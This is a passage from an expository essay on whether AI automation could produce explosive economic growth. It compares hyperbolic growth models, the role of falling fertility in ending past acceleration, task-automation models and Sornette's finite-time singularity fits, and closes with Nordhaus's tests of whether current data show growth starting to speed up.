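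In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano makes a simpler comparison without regressions. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The actual increase was far smaller (42-fold in Roodman's series), so growth must have sped up. But Christiano concedes that the figure for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If population only doubled between 1 and 1700, the same calculation gives roughly a hundredfold increase for the earlier period, and the evidence for acceleration largely disappears.

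They also disagree about which view should be the default. Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters and because growth rose gradually after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel gives more weight to economic historians, most of whom describe the industrial revolution as a change in how growth worked. It began in Britain, while China had about thirty times as many people and made little technological progress. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, which loosely limited production. Garfinkel also attributes some of the growth after 1500 to potatoes and maize from the Americas, a piece of luck that a growth law should not have to explain. Christiano answers that a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China is small on this timescale and within the randomness that a model like Roodman's allows.

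Garfinkel makes the stronger argument about the ancient data, which cannot support a particular value of B or a date for the singularity. Roodman also finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because output in 1820 was so far above the model's forecast. But even if growth has accelerated in steps, that does not imply it will stay at 3%. Garfinkel thinks that someone judging only from the two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%.

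### Models that exclude a break in advance

Forecasting models with a constant long-run average have the opposite fault. They make a regime change look almost impossible, though they include no test for one. One example is the model of growth across countries by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, one of the low-frequency models described earlier.

A model that doesn't allow for structural breaks would be slow to reflect a new regime. Suppose output per person grew by 2% a year for 120 years and then by 6% a year for a decade. The average over the whole period would rise only to 2.3%, and the model would forecast a return to about that rate. A model that allowed breaks might instead forecast continued growth of about 6%, which would be too high if the decade were a long boom rather than a lasting change.

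Many longer forecasts make a similar assumption less explicitly. According to Davidson, most of the papers that project GWP to 2100 treat technology as exogenous and usually let it improve at a constant rate. Several of these papers supply growth figures for climate research. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, all the experts were 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, so their confidence is weak evidence about whether the longer record should change the forecast.

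The constant-average method would have failed badly in 1820. In Roodman's series, growth averaged about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820 and 2% over the next 150 years. The method works well between breaks, and the past century has been a favourable period for it.

To allow for a break, a forecaster has to estimate how often breaks occur, and the estimate depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. If there have been two breaks since 10,000 BCE, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and breaks are equally likely in any year, the chance of another in the next 80 years is a little over 1%. Christiano thinks counting doublings of output makes more sense, because a faster-growing economy changes more in a year. GWP has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% growth it would double more than three times in 80 years. On that basis, the chance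 of another break is about one in three.

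## Finding what stopped growth from accelerating, and whether AI would restart it

A statistical test can date a break in growth but cannot show whether the break will last, which depends on its cause. Davidson thinks growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer leads to more people.

### How smaller families broke the loop

In Davidson's account, growth followed the loop in Kremer's model until about 1880. Extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Then people in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States began having fewer children even though their incomes were rising.

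Population kept growing after that, but extra output no longer made it grow faster. The extra output made people richer and better educated instead, so labour stopped being an accumulable input. Capital was still accumulable, but it can't sustain an acceleration alone. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which raises output until there is nobody left to use them.

This explanation fits the dates of both slowdowns. In the rich countries, birth rates fell from about 1880 and frontier growth stopped rising around 1900. Worldwide, population growth kept rising until 1968, and Roodman's model overpredicts GWP from 1960. A single break in every country at once would not explain why frontier growth departed from the old law some sixty years before world growth did. The match is not conclusive, because the post-war boom also ended soon after 1968.

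Smaller families can explain only part of why growth stopped accelerating. Research must also have become harder, because the large rise in the number of researchers described earlier did not speed up growth.

### Models that predict their own break

Two models reproduce the acceleration and its end. As Davidson describes them, they start with the same feedback loop as Kremer's model but add a rule that eventually lowers fertility.

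In Charles Jones's 2001 model, better technology leads to more people and faster invention while people are poor. Once they are rich enough, further gains in income lead them to have fewer children, and growth stops accelerating. Someone who fitted a hyperbolic curve to output from this model would find a structural break even though no parameter had changed, because the curve leaves out fertility.

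Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model makes fertility depend on how fast technology improves. Faster progress leads to smaller families, which slows growth, and slower progress has the opposite effects, so growth tends to stabilise. Recent experience offers little support for the claim that slower progress raises fertility, since growth has slowed in many rich countries without a return to large families.

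The two models give similar accounts of the past but have different implications for the future. After the fall in fertility, Jones's model behaves like the semi-endogenous models described earlier, so growth slows if population growth does. Galor and Weil's behaves like Romer's, in which a constant population can sustain constant growth. Davidson finds the semi-endogenous version more plausible but is wary of trusting either model too far, because both are complicated and were designed to reproduce these historical patterns. Jones's model also needs a rise in the share of people doing research around the industrial revolution, so the loop alone does not explain that episode.

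Most papers on very long-run growth don't include the loop. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, technology improves for reasons outside the model, and growth rises once, when technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need less land. If that is what happened, there was no loop for falling birth rates to break or for AI to restore. AI could still raise growth, but past acceleration would be no reason to expect it.

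### Whether research simply became harder

The main rival explanation is that diminishing returns to research became steeper in the twentieth century. The best-known estimate of those returns is from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek summarise the result as a ratio of about a third, meaning that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year.

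Davidson answers with two counterfactuals. Growth models imply that growth would have kept accelerating despite these diminishing returns if population had continued to respond to output. And because fertility fell, acceleration would have ended even if returns had diminished much less steeply.

A condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) can be used to check both claims. The paper assumes that society pays for research out of output. Growth is then hyperbolic if the returns to research, which the paper puts at 0.32, and the exponent on accumulable inputs in production add up to more than 1. If each input earns what it adds to output, that exponent equals those inputs' share of output. The table uses Kremer's figure of a third for land's share in a farming economy, and Trammell and Korinek's shares of 5% for natural resources and 33% for capital in a modern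 one.

| Economy | Share going to accumulable inputs | Share plus returns to research | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, population follows output | 0.67 | 0.99 | Borderline |
| Modern, if population still followed output | 0.95 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Modern, only capital accumulable | 0.33 | 0.65 | No |
| Modern, AI does all the work | 0.95 | 1.27 | Yes |

The two middle rows support Davidson. If population had still followed output, growth would have stopped accelerating only if the returns to research had fallen below 0.05. With capital as the only input that could accumulate, the acceleration would have continued only if those returns had exceeded 0.67, about twice the estimate.

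The estimate may be too low. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded. Correcting for this raises the returns to research to about 0.6. The sum in the third row is then 0.93, still slightly below 1.

The first row fits the theory less well, because a farming economy with modern returns to research would hardly accelerate. Research may have been easier then, or land's share may have been less than a third, which Kremer considered a generous figure. If neither was true, the loop was too weak to explain the historical acceleration.

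A more serious difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio between how much extra researchers contribute and how quickly ideas become harder to find. That ratio could be a third whether both numbers are large or tiny. If both are close to zero, progress depends on experiments that have to be done one after another, and extra researchers barely speed it up. In that case, more people would never have accelerated growth much, and millions of AI researchers might not either. Davidson thinks it is reasonable to be unsure why the acceleration ended, though he considers falling fertility the crucial factor.

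### What changes if machines can replace workers

The last row of the table has the same sum as the second because AI systems would take the place of the missing people. Davidson imagines robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Labour would then be accumulable again, because society could invest output in building more robots, and the larger workforce would produce more output and more ideas.

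Economists state the key condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1, so a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can produce. If AI raised it above 1, enough capital could replace any worker.

Growth would then speed up even without automated research. Trammell and Korinek consider a machine that can build a fixed number of new machines each year. The stock of machines, and with it output, grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising. The number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

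A fixed supply of land weakens this result. With population constant, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of output that goes to inputs that cannot accumulate. Today that share is about two-thirds, so technological progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced all labour, and natural resources still earned 5% of output, the same progress would give growth of 20%. That is below the threshold for explosive growth, but technology would probably improve faster than 1% a year.

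Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year, holding technology constant and assuming that AI workers and capital both come from investment. An AI system that does one person's work would have to cost less than $150,000 times the saving rate raised to the power of 10/7. They put the cost at $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the computation the human brain performs, so saving a fifth of output would be enough. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to save all its output. But they expect hardware costs to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in roughly eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

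The effects of automating research alone are less certain. With returns to research at a third and population growing by 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formulas imply that long-run technological progress rises only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, because output grows too slowly to fund the extra research that each advance requires. Progress could still surge temporarily by a large amount. They estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The surge might last long enough to produce the technology for automating everything else.

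The long-run effect would also be larger if AI research had higher returns than human research. Computers can work as one large system, whereas human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, and developers can copy their most capable model as often as they like. But research may need data that only real economic activity generates, and firms may invest less in inventions if rivals can quickly replace them.

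### Full and partial automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the standard model of partial automation in 2019. In the model, output requires many tasks. People or machines can do the tasks that technology has made automatable, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so more of one is a poor substitute for another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter can't serve many customers.

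In this model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady, because each time the number of remaining tasks halves, workers can put twice as much effort into each one. This answers the objection that decades of automation have not accelerated growth. To accelerate it, AI would have to automate a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Once machines can do every task, nothing limits the accumulation of capital, and growth becomes explosive as long as machines keep improving.

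The three economists also found a case in which growth explodes without full automation. The elasticity of substitution between inputs must be exactly 1, so that unlimited amounts of one can make up for a shortage of another. Capital's combined role in production and research must also be large enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If returns to research are a third and capital does all the research, capital's share of output would have to exceed two-thirds, twice its present level. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that Trammell found and repaired an error in the original proof of this result, and that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced a more elegant proof.

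When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, partial automation can raise output only up to a limit, but that limit can be very high. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI makes 90% of tasks practically free. Those tasks no longer hold production back, which raises output tenfold. The people who used to do them can move to the remaining 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, and output rises tenfold again. This is how Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold increase in output with a tenth of tasks still not automated.

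The same formula gives these results for other cases, starting from an economy in which people do everything.

| Tasks still done by people | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in output, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 27-fold |
| 5% | 400-fold | 72-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 720-fold |
| None | No limit from tasks | No limit from tasks |

Whether growth passes 30% a year depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold increase over 17 years means growth of just over 30% a year, while the same increase over 50 years means just under 10%. Afterwards, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

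*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gets much smaller gains from a similar model. It supposes that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18%. Part of the difference is that the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers, half the labour force, all moved into the remaining jobs, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%. That is still small, because the other two-thirds of the economy continues to limit total output.

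The choice of elasticity also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, taken from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. But part of that replacement happens when firms automate new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower. That favours a figure nearer 0.3, although even 0.3 allows enormous gains with enough automation.

### How quickly the last tasks disappear

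In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how long that might take. In their model, automation produces ideas, which speed up further automation. They run one simulation in which machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

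| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Only if machines can eventually do every task, and not for at least 75 years | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

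The strength of the loop in this model depends mainly on the initial rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise that strength in one number. When they reduce the model to a single equation, growth follows the hyperbolic law, with a scale exponent equal to that number minus 1. The exponent is about −0.05 in the private business version and about 1.06 in the computing version. Historical automation thus puts the economy close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth, and a modest change in the speed of automation could move the economy to either side.

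The measurement of past automation is therefore important, but it is the weakest part of the paper. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of them machines had taken over by various years. In the main version, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true rate, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

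Whether some tasks will always need people makes little difference in the near term. In the private business version, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines can eventually do everything with one in which about 3% of tasks remain out of reach. The two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether machines could ever comfort a patient or run a kindergarten therefore matters mostly for the distant future, unless automation becomes much faster than it has been.

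Trammell and Korinek doubt that such tasks can remain unautomated forever. New jobs may keep appearing, but people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched them all could do the new jobs too. Rising wages would also eventually make even expensive machines worth building. The exceptions are jobs that customers want a human to do, such as childcare, sport and religious services. People might keep paying humans for these services without limiting the production of anything else.

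Other economists expect automation to be much faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which discoveries in one sector aid research in the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances quickly enough.

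*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) also objects mainly to the timing. The post puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040, somewhat above the figure in the March version of their paper, and predicts at least 30% by then on the grounds that automation will come earlier. Both sides accept that growth can explode once machines do nearly everything, but they disagree about whether that will take years or several decades. Past growth figures can't settle this because none comes from a period of such rapid automation.

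### Resources, construction times and regulation

Natural resources could take over from labour as the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the near future, because resources' share of output is below 5% and sunlight delivers energy more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. If resources become scarce, that share will rise. With returns to research at a third, their model implies that growth would keep accelerating until the share reached about a third. Their argument is weaker if growth is very fast, because studies find that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods and better over long ones. An economy that doubled every two years would have little time to adapt.

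Construction takes time as well. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and having more AI workers reduce the predicted growth rate only slightly, but delays are a greater problem for a forecast of infinite output. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a singularity requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a cycle always takes two years, output cannot become infinite by a fixed date, though it can still grow by 30% a year if each cycle raises it by 69%.

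Governments could also slow automation by limiting the training of large AI models or by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Required supervision would turn a task that machines could do into a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to cooperate for decades while each had a strong incentive to automate anyway. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, and smugglers defeated both bans. The example is only partly relevant, because England was trying to keep the technology from other countries while using it freely at home. A hospital cannot evade a domestic safety rule as easily as a smuggler can cross a border. A delay of a few decades would falsify many of the forecasts.

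Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, though only by catching up with richer countries, and some individual businesses grow by 30% a year. But neither is a whole frontier economy, which has to produce its own new technology and cannot draw workers and materials from elsewhere.

### Using the models outside their tested range

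Erdil and Besiroglu warn that every forecast of explosive growth extends economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Davidson replies that people who ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong repeatedly in the past. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened, but it doesn't show that the models' parameters will still hold at that speed. Bloom and colleagues measured the returns to research done by humans, and the 5% share for natural resources comes from a world economy growing at about 3%.

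Some of the conclusions can hold even if those numbers are far off. If AI replaces all labour, the sum in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is 1.27, so the returns to research could fall by four-fifths and growth would still accelerate. The dates are far more sensitive to such errors, as the two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model show. Davidson gives more than a one-in-three chance that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and caution against high confidence in that estimate.

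## Interpreting a forecast of infinite output

World output cannot become infinite in 2047 or any other year, so the hyperbolic equation must stop describing the economy before its singularity. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette think the singularity date shows roughly when growth will enter a new regime. If they are right, an extreme forecast is useful even though nobody believes it literally.

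### The argument that infinities mark transitions

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, borrow this idea from physics. One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles round faster and faster, and an idealised equation gives it infinite speed at a definite moment. In reality, drag from the air and the table stops the coin at about that moment, so the equation predicts roughly when the motion stops, even though the coin never reaches infinite speed. In their view, the singularity in a growth equation similarly foreshadows a change of regime.

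Johansen and Sornette (2001) fit accelerating curves to two thousand years of world population and gross world product, and to stock-market indices, including one for US shares that starts in 1790. They estimate that the transition to a new regime will occur in 2052, give or take ten years. They argue that familiar kinds of invention cannot prevent it, because invention feeds the acceleration.

Population growth had been slowing for three decades when Johansen and Sornette wrote in 2001, and they count this in favour of their forecast. They argue that friction and the finite size of any real system round off a singularity, so growth should slow before the predicted date. Population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before that date, but 80 years is only 4% of the period their data cover. They conclude that humanity has already entered the transition.

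This makes the claim hard to test, because faster growth would have been taken as evidence that a singularity was approaching, and slower growth is taken as evidence that the rounding-off has begun. An error of 80 years may be small relative to two millennia, but it is longer than the horizon of most economic forecasts.

The coin is also a favourable example because its motion has a physical reason to end when the equation gives infinite speed. By then the coin has lost its energy and lies flat, whereas the growth equation contains nothing that runs out at the singularity. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) make a similar point about hyperbolic models in general. These models leave out the limits that would slow growth, so the singularity date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". A date that seems to match a real event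 can be a coincidence. For example, one earlier fit put the singularity in world output per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

Johansen and Sornette offer several scenarios for the new regime but do not claim to know what it would be. The scenarios include a severe recession caused by environmental damage and a smooth change to a society that values knowledge over material wealth. In another, people colonise space and growth accelerates again, towards a new singularity centuries later.

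### How loosely the data fix the date

The range of 2042 to 2062 comes from the population data. Johansen and Sornette fitted a hyperbolic curve with added waves, each about 2.8 times shorter than the last as the singularity approaches. Adding the waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, though the fit should improve anyway because the curve with waves has seven adjustable parameters instead of four.

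They repeated the fit on eight versions of the record, adding or removing a few observations at either end. Seven gave dates within the range. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a date outside it, and they left it out. The ten-year margin therefore shows how far the date moves when a few observations change, and has no known probability of containing the true date. Even on the original record, the wavy curve had a second solution with a singularity in 2079, and the curve without waves gave 2078.

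The evidence from output is weaker still. Johansen and Sornette set the date by hand at 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating it from GWP, and found that the curve fitted satisfactorily each time. They also fitted the logarithm of GWP, partly to reduce the effect of inflation, although the GWP series already excludes inflation. To support their date, they cite a separate study of economic crises since the Neolithic, which gave 2080 plus or minus 30 years. That range overlaps theirs only between 2050 and 2062.

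The date is uncertain because the growth rate equals the curve's exponent (1/B) divided by the number of years left, so a later singularity with a higher exponent can give the same growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) lists the exponents that Johansen and Sornette found for three dates they had chosen by hand. The table adds their estimate of 2078 and the growth rates each curve implies.

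| Singularity | Exponent | Growth in 1900 | Growth in 1950 | Growth in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (chosen) | 0.88 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 2040 (chosen) | 1.01 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 2050 (chosen) | 1.14 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 2078 (estimated) | 1.9 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The first three curves give the same growth in 1950 to within a tenth of a percentage point, though their singularities are up to 20 years apart. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that when they leave the singularity date free, many combinations fit almost equally well.

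All four curves already gave the wrong growth rate when they were published. World population grew from five billion to six billion in the 12 years to 1999, or about 1.5% a year. The curve with a singularity in 2078 implies that it would then double to about 12 billion by 2023, but it reached only 8.1 billion. Johansen and Sornette expected a shortfall but gave no formula for its size.

Their most specific forecast was that the Dow Jones index of US shares would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. It came from a more elaborate wavy curve with a singularity in 2053. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, which left about two and a half years for the further 150% rise to 100,000.

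### Hyperinflation and financial bubbles

The world economy has only one history, which is not enough to tell how often forecast singularities precede transitions. Sornette has applied the same method to hyperinflation and financial bubbles, which end far more often and so provide more cases.

*Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, by Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, models a feedback loop between prices and expectations. In an older model by the economist Phillip Cagan, people expect prices to keep rising as fast as they have been, and inflation stays constant. The new model adds a term that is negligible when inflation is low but dominates when it is high. People then expect inflation to exceed its recent rate and raise their prices to match, which makes the expectation come true. In the model, the inflation rate grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite on a definite date.

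| Country | Data end | Fitted singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 November 1923 | 1 or 18 December 1923 |
| Hungary | 15 July 1946 | 3 September 1946 |
| Peru | 1990 | September 1990 or April 1991 |
| Bolivia | 1985 | December 1986 |
| Israel, Brazil and Nicaragua | 1985 to 1994 | Between 2020 and 2080 |

Where the table gives two dates, they come from two versions of the curve. The results are impressive for Germany and Hungary, whose dates hardly move when the fit uses only the second half of the data, while Bolivia's moves by several years. For Israel, Brazil and Nicaragua, the method put the end of hyperinflation decades too late. Sornette and his co-authors suspect that inflation there had already begun to level off, which distorted the fit. They got plausible dates only by fitting the price level instead of its logarithm, and they concede that these fits have much less predictive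 power.

That failure matters for the argument about population. If the method becomes unreliable once a transition has begun, it should be unreliable for a population whose growth peaked around 1970. The successful cases also rely on hindsight, because each data series stops around the time hyperinflation ended. A real forecast would have to give the date while prices were still accelerating and nobody knew when the series should end.

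In bubbles, the feedback comes from investors. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, describe how a rising price attracts buyers, whose demand pushes it up further. The price rises faster than exponentially, often with the same shortening waves, until a crash or a substantial correction. They compare a late-stage bubble to a ruler balanced upright on one finger. Any small disturbance can topple it, so identifying the one that did explains little.

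Johansen and Sornette cite the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2000 as cases that fit the pattern, along with 21 bubbles in Latin American and Asian markets. But a list of crashes doesn't show how often the pattern appears without a crash. Sornette and Cauwels's observatory in Zurich monitors more than 25,000 financial series every day. If the pattern appeared by chance in only 1% of them, it would produce more than 250 false alarms. Sornette and Cauwels also define a bubble as unsustainable growth, so calling something a bubble assumes that it will end.

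Even a perfect record in these two fields would be a poor guide to forecasting world output. A share price can fall back towards the value of the company's future profits, and a government can end hyperinflation by replacing the currency, as Hungary did in 1946. Forecasters who know these mechanisms can tell the direction of the change in advance, but nobody has identified an equivalent for the world economy.

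### Whether the infinity discredits the equation

On a more sceptical reading, an equation with a singularity is a bad equation. Solow (1994) made the remark about output exceeding any stated bound before Christmas. A model in which output eventually passes every level may only be too optimistic about the distant future, but one in which this happens by a known date makes a prediction that is certainly false.

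Davidson replies that models hold only within limits. This is a fair answer, because exponential equations also give implausible results when extended far enough. At 3% growth a year, output in a thousand years would be about seven trillion times its present size, yet economists sensibly use exponential equations to forecast the next decade. But the reply doesn't establish whether growth of 30% a year falls within the limits of a hyperbolic equation.

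Roodman looks for those limits in what the equation leaves out, and suggests three candidates. The first is that the equation treats time as continuous, whereas people invest and invent in steps. Sornette and colleagues explain that once the doubling time is as short as one step, it stops shrinking, so growth stays extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Roodman thinks this changes little in practice, because output would still become enormous.

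The second omission is people's ability to change how they divide output between consumption and investment, which Roodman's equations largely fix in advance. This matters little near a steady state, but growth of 30% a year would change the reasons for saving. People might save more because returns were so high, or less because they expected to be much richer soon.

The third is physical. The economy depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior, but standard growth models let production draw on natural resources without using them up. Roodman's many-input model held the stock of resources fixed, and output still exploded.

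Roodman reran the exploding simulation to see what depletion would do, adding a stock of resources that regrows by 0.1% a year and loses 0.01 units for every unit of output. The stock starts at 1, so it grows as long as output is below about 0.1. The extra resources from this long early phase bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output takes off, losses exceed regrowth, the stock falls sharply and output drops to zero.

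The collapse depends on the severe assumption that damage to resources is determined by how much the economy produces and not by how much of the stock remains. A booming economy therefore uses up everything, and output falls to zero. Losing 90% of resources would by itself reduce output by only a fifth, because their exponent in this model is just 0.1. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, not least because people would respond to the shortage. Still, the simulation counters part of Solow's objection by showing that a model of accelerating growth need not produce an infinity. Roodman draws the broader lesson that the world economy is less stable, in either direction, than standard growth theory implies.

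### Rounding off the curve

Other researchers use a hyperbola for past growth but modify it near the singularity. Yakovenko plots one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when B is 1. The data follow such a line from about 1800 to 2000. If extended, the line reaches zero in 2030, but the data after 2000 curve above it.

To match this, Yakovenko replaces the number of years left, T − t, with

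√((T − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. When the singularity is centuries away, the extra term makes almost no difference. In 2030 itself, the expression equals 32 instead of zero, so population reaches a peak instead of infinity. The fitted peak is 8.23 billion, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062.

The fall comes from squaring T − t in the formula, which makes the years after 2030 a near mirror image of the years before. The figure for 2062 is therefore roughly the curve's figure for 1998. The data, which end in 2023, contain no decline. World population has since reached about 8.3 billion, above the predicted peak, and is still growing. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko says a delay of a decade or two would not alter the main findings, but the UN's date is more than five decades after 2030.

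The curve also fits the growth rate badly. It has growth peaking at about 1.6% in 1998, 30 years after the actual peak of 2.1%.

Population forecasts depend on how the hyperbola is modified to remove its singularity. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fits a hyperbola to the years 400 to 1900, with a singularity in 1980, and modifies it so that population levels off at 10.2 billion. For 2050, Taagepera's curve gives 9.3 billion people and Yakovenko's gives about 7 billion. Taagepera warns that estimating a ceiling from early growth can lead to large errors, and notes that a 1924 forecast put the ceiling at 2 billion, which the population passed almost immediately.

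Output could also follow a third path, in which its growth rate levels off and it keeps rising exponentially, much as it has in frontier economies over the past century. The hyperbola is compatible with a peak, a plateau and steady growth, so choosing among them requires knowing what is slowing the process, such as falling birth rates.

### How long before the singularity the equation could fail

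If growth followed the equation until output reached some limit, the size of that limit would determine how early the equation failed, given B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047.

| Limit, as a multiple of output in 2019 | Time left until the singularity | Growth rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 years | 9.5% |
| 10 | 8 years | 23% |
| 100 | 2 years | 82% |
| 5,000 | 3 months | 700% |

In the last row, the economy would use roughly all the sunlight that reaches the earth, if energy use rose in proportion to output. Roodman's example of growth at 1% an hour would come even later, about a week before the singularity. Explosive growth could happen before the economy reached limits this remote. On this curve, growth passes 30% a year when output is about 16 times its 2019 level, so a limit on output below that level would prevent explosive growth.

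The singularity date is the same in every row, so it cannot help a forecaster choose between them. It also does not show whether output would stop at the limit, fall back from it or continue upward more slowly. Growth is 3% where the equation implies 7%, which suggests that the equation may already have failed. If it has, a transition need not occur near 2047.

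## Checking current economic data for the start of faster growth

If machines began to replace workers on a large scale, the change would probably appear in other data before it appeared in total output growth. Firms have to buy machines before using them, so investment would rise early, along with the share of computers and software in the capital stock. As the machines took over work, more of national income would go to their owners. Lenders who expected to be much richer would ask for higher interest rates, perhaps years in advance. Ordinary booms and recessions would hide the first percentage point or two of any increase in output growth.

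### Nordhaus's model and tests

The economist William Nordhaus turned this reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year rather than infinite output. His model holds the number of workers constant and makes capital 10% more productive each year. It sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25, so machines replace workers fairly easily. Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

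A rise in capital's share of income is an early sign of faster growth in this model. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the 0.2 power of effective capital (the quantity of capital adjusted for its productivity) per worker. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and effective capital grows by 10% a year. After 24 years, effective capital is ten times as large, the income ratio is 1.58 times as large, and capital earns 51% of income. Capital's contribution to growth is its income share times its growth rate, so that contribution rises only from 4 percentage points to 5.1. The 11-point rise in capital's share is much easier to notice than the one-point rise in growth. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year only when capital's share is about 80%.

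Summaries of the paper differ on the number of tests. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, refers to seven tests, of which five fail and two point to a singularity in about a hundred years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six. The table covers both lists.

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
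|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Slowing |
| Wage growth | Rising | Slowing |
| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly |
| Productivity growth missing from official figures | Rising | No sign of it |
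| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by about 0.5 points a year, reaching 80% around 2100 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |

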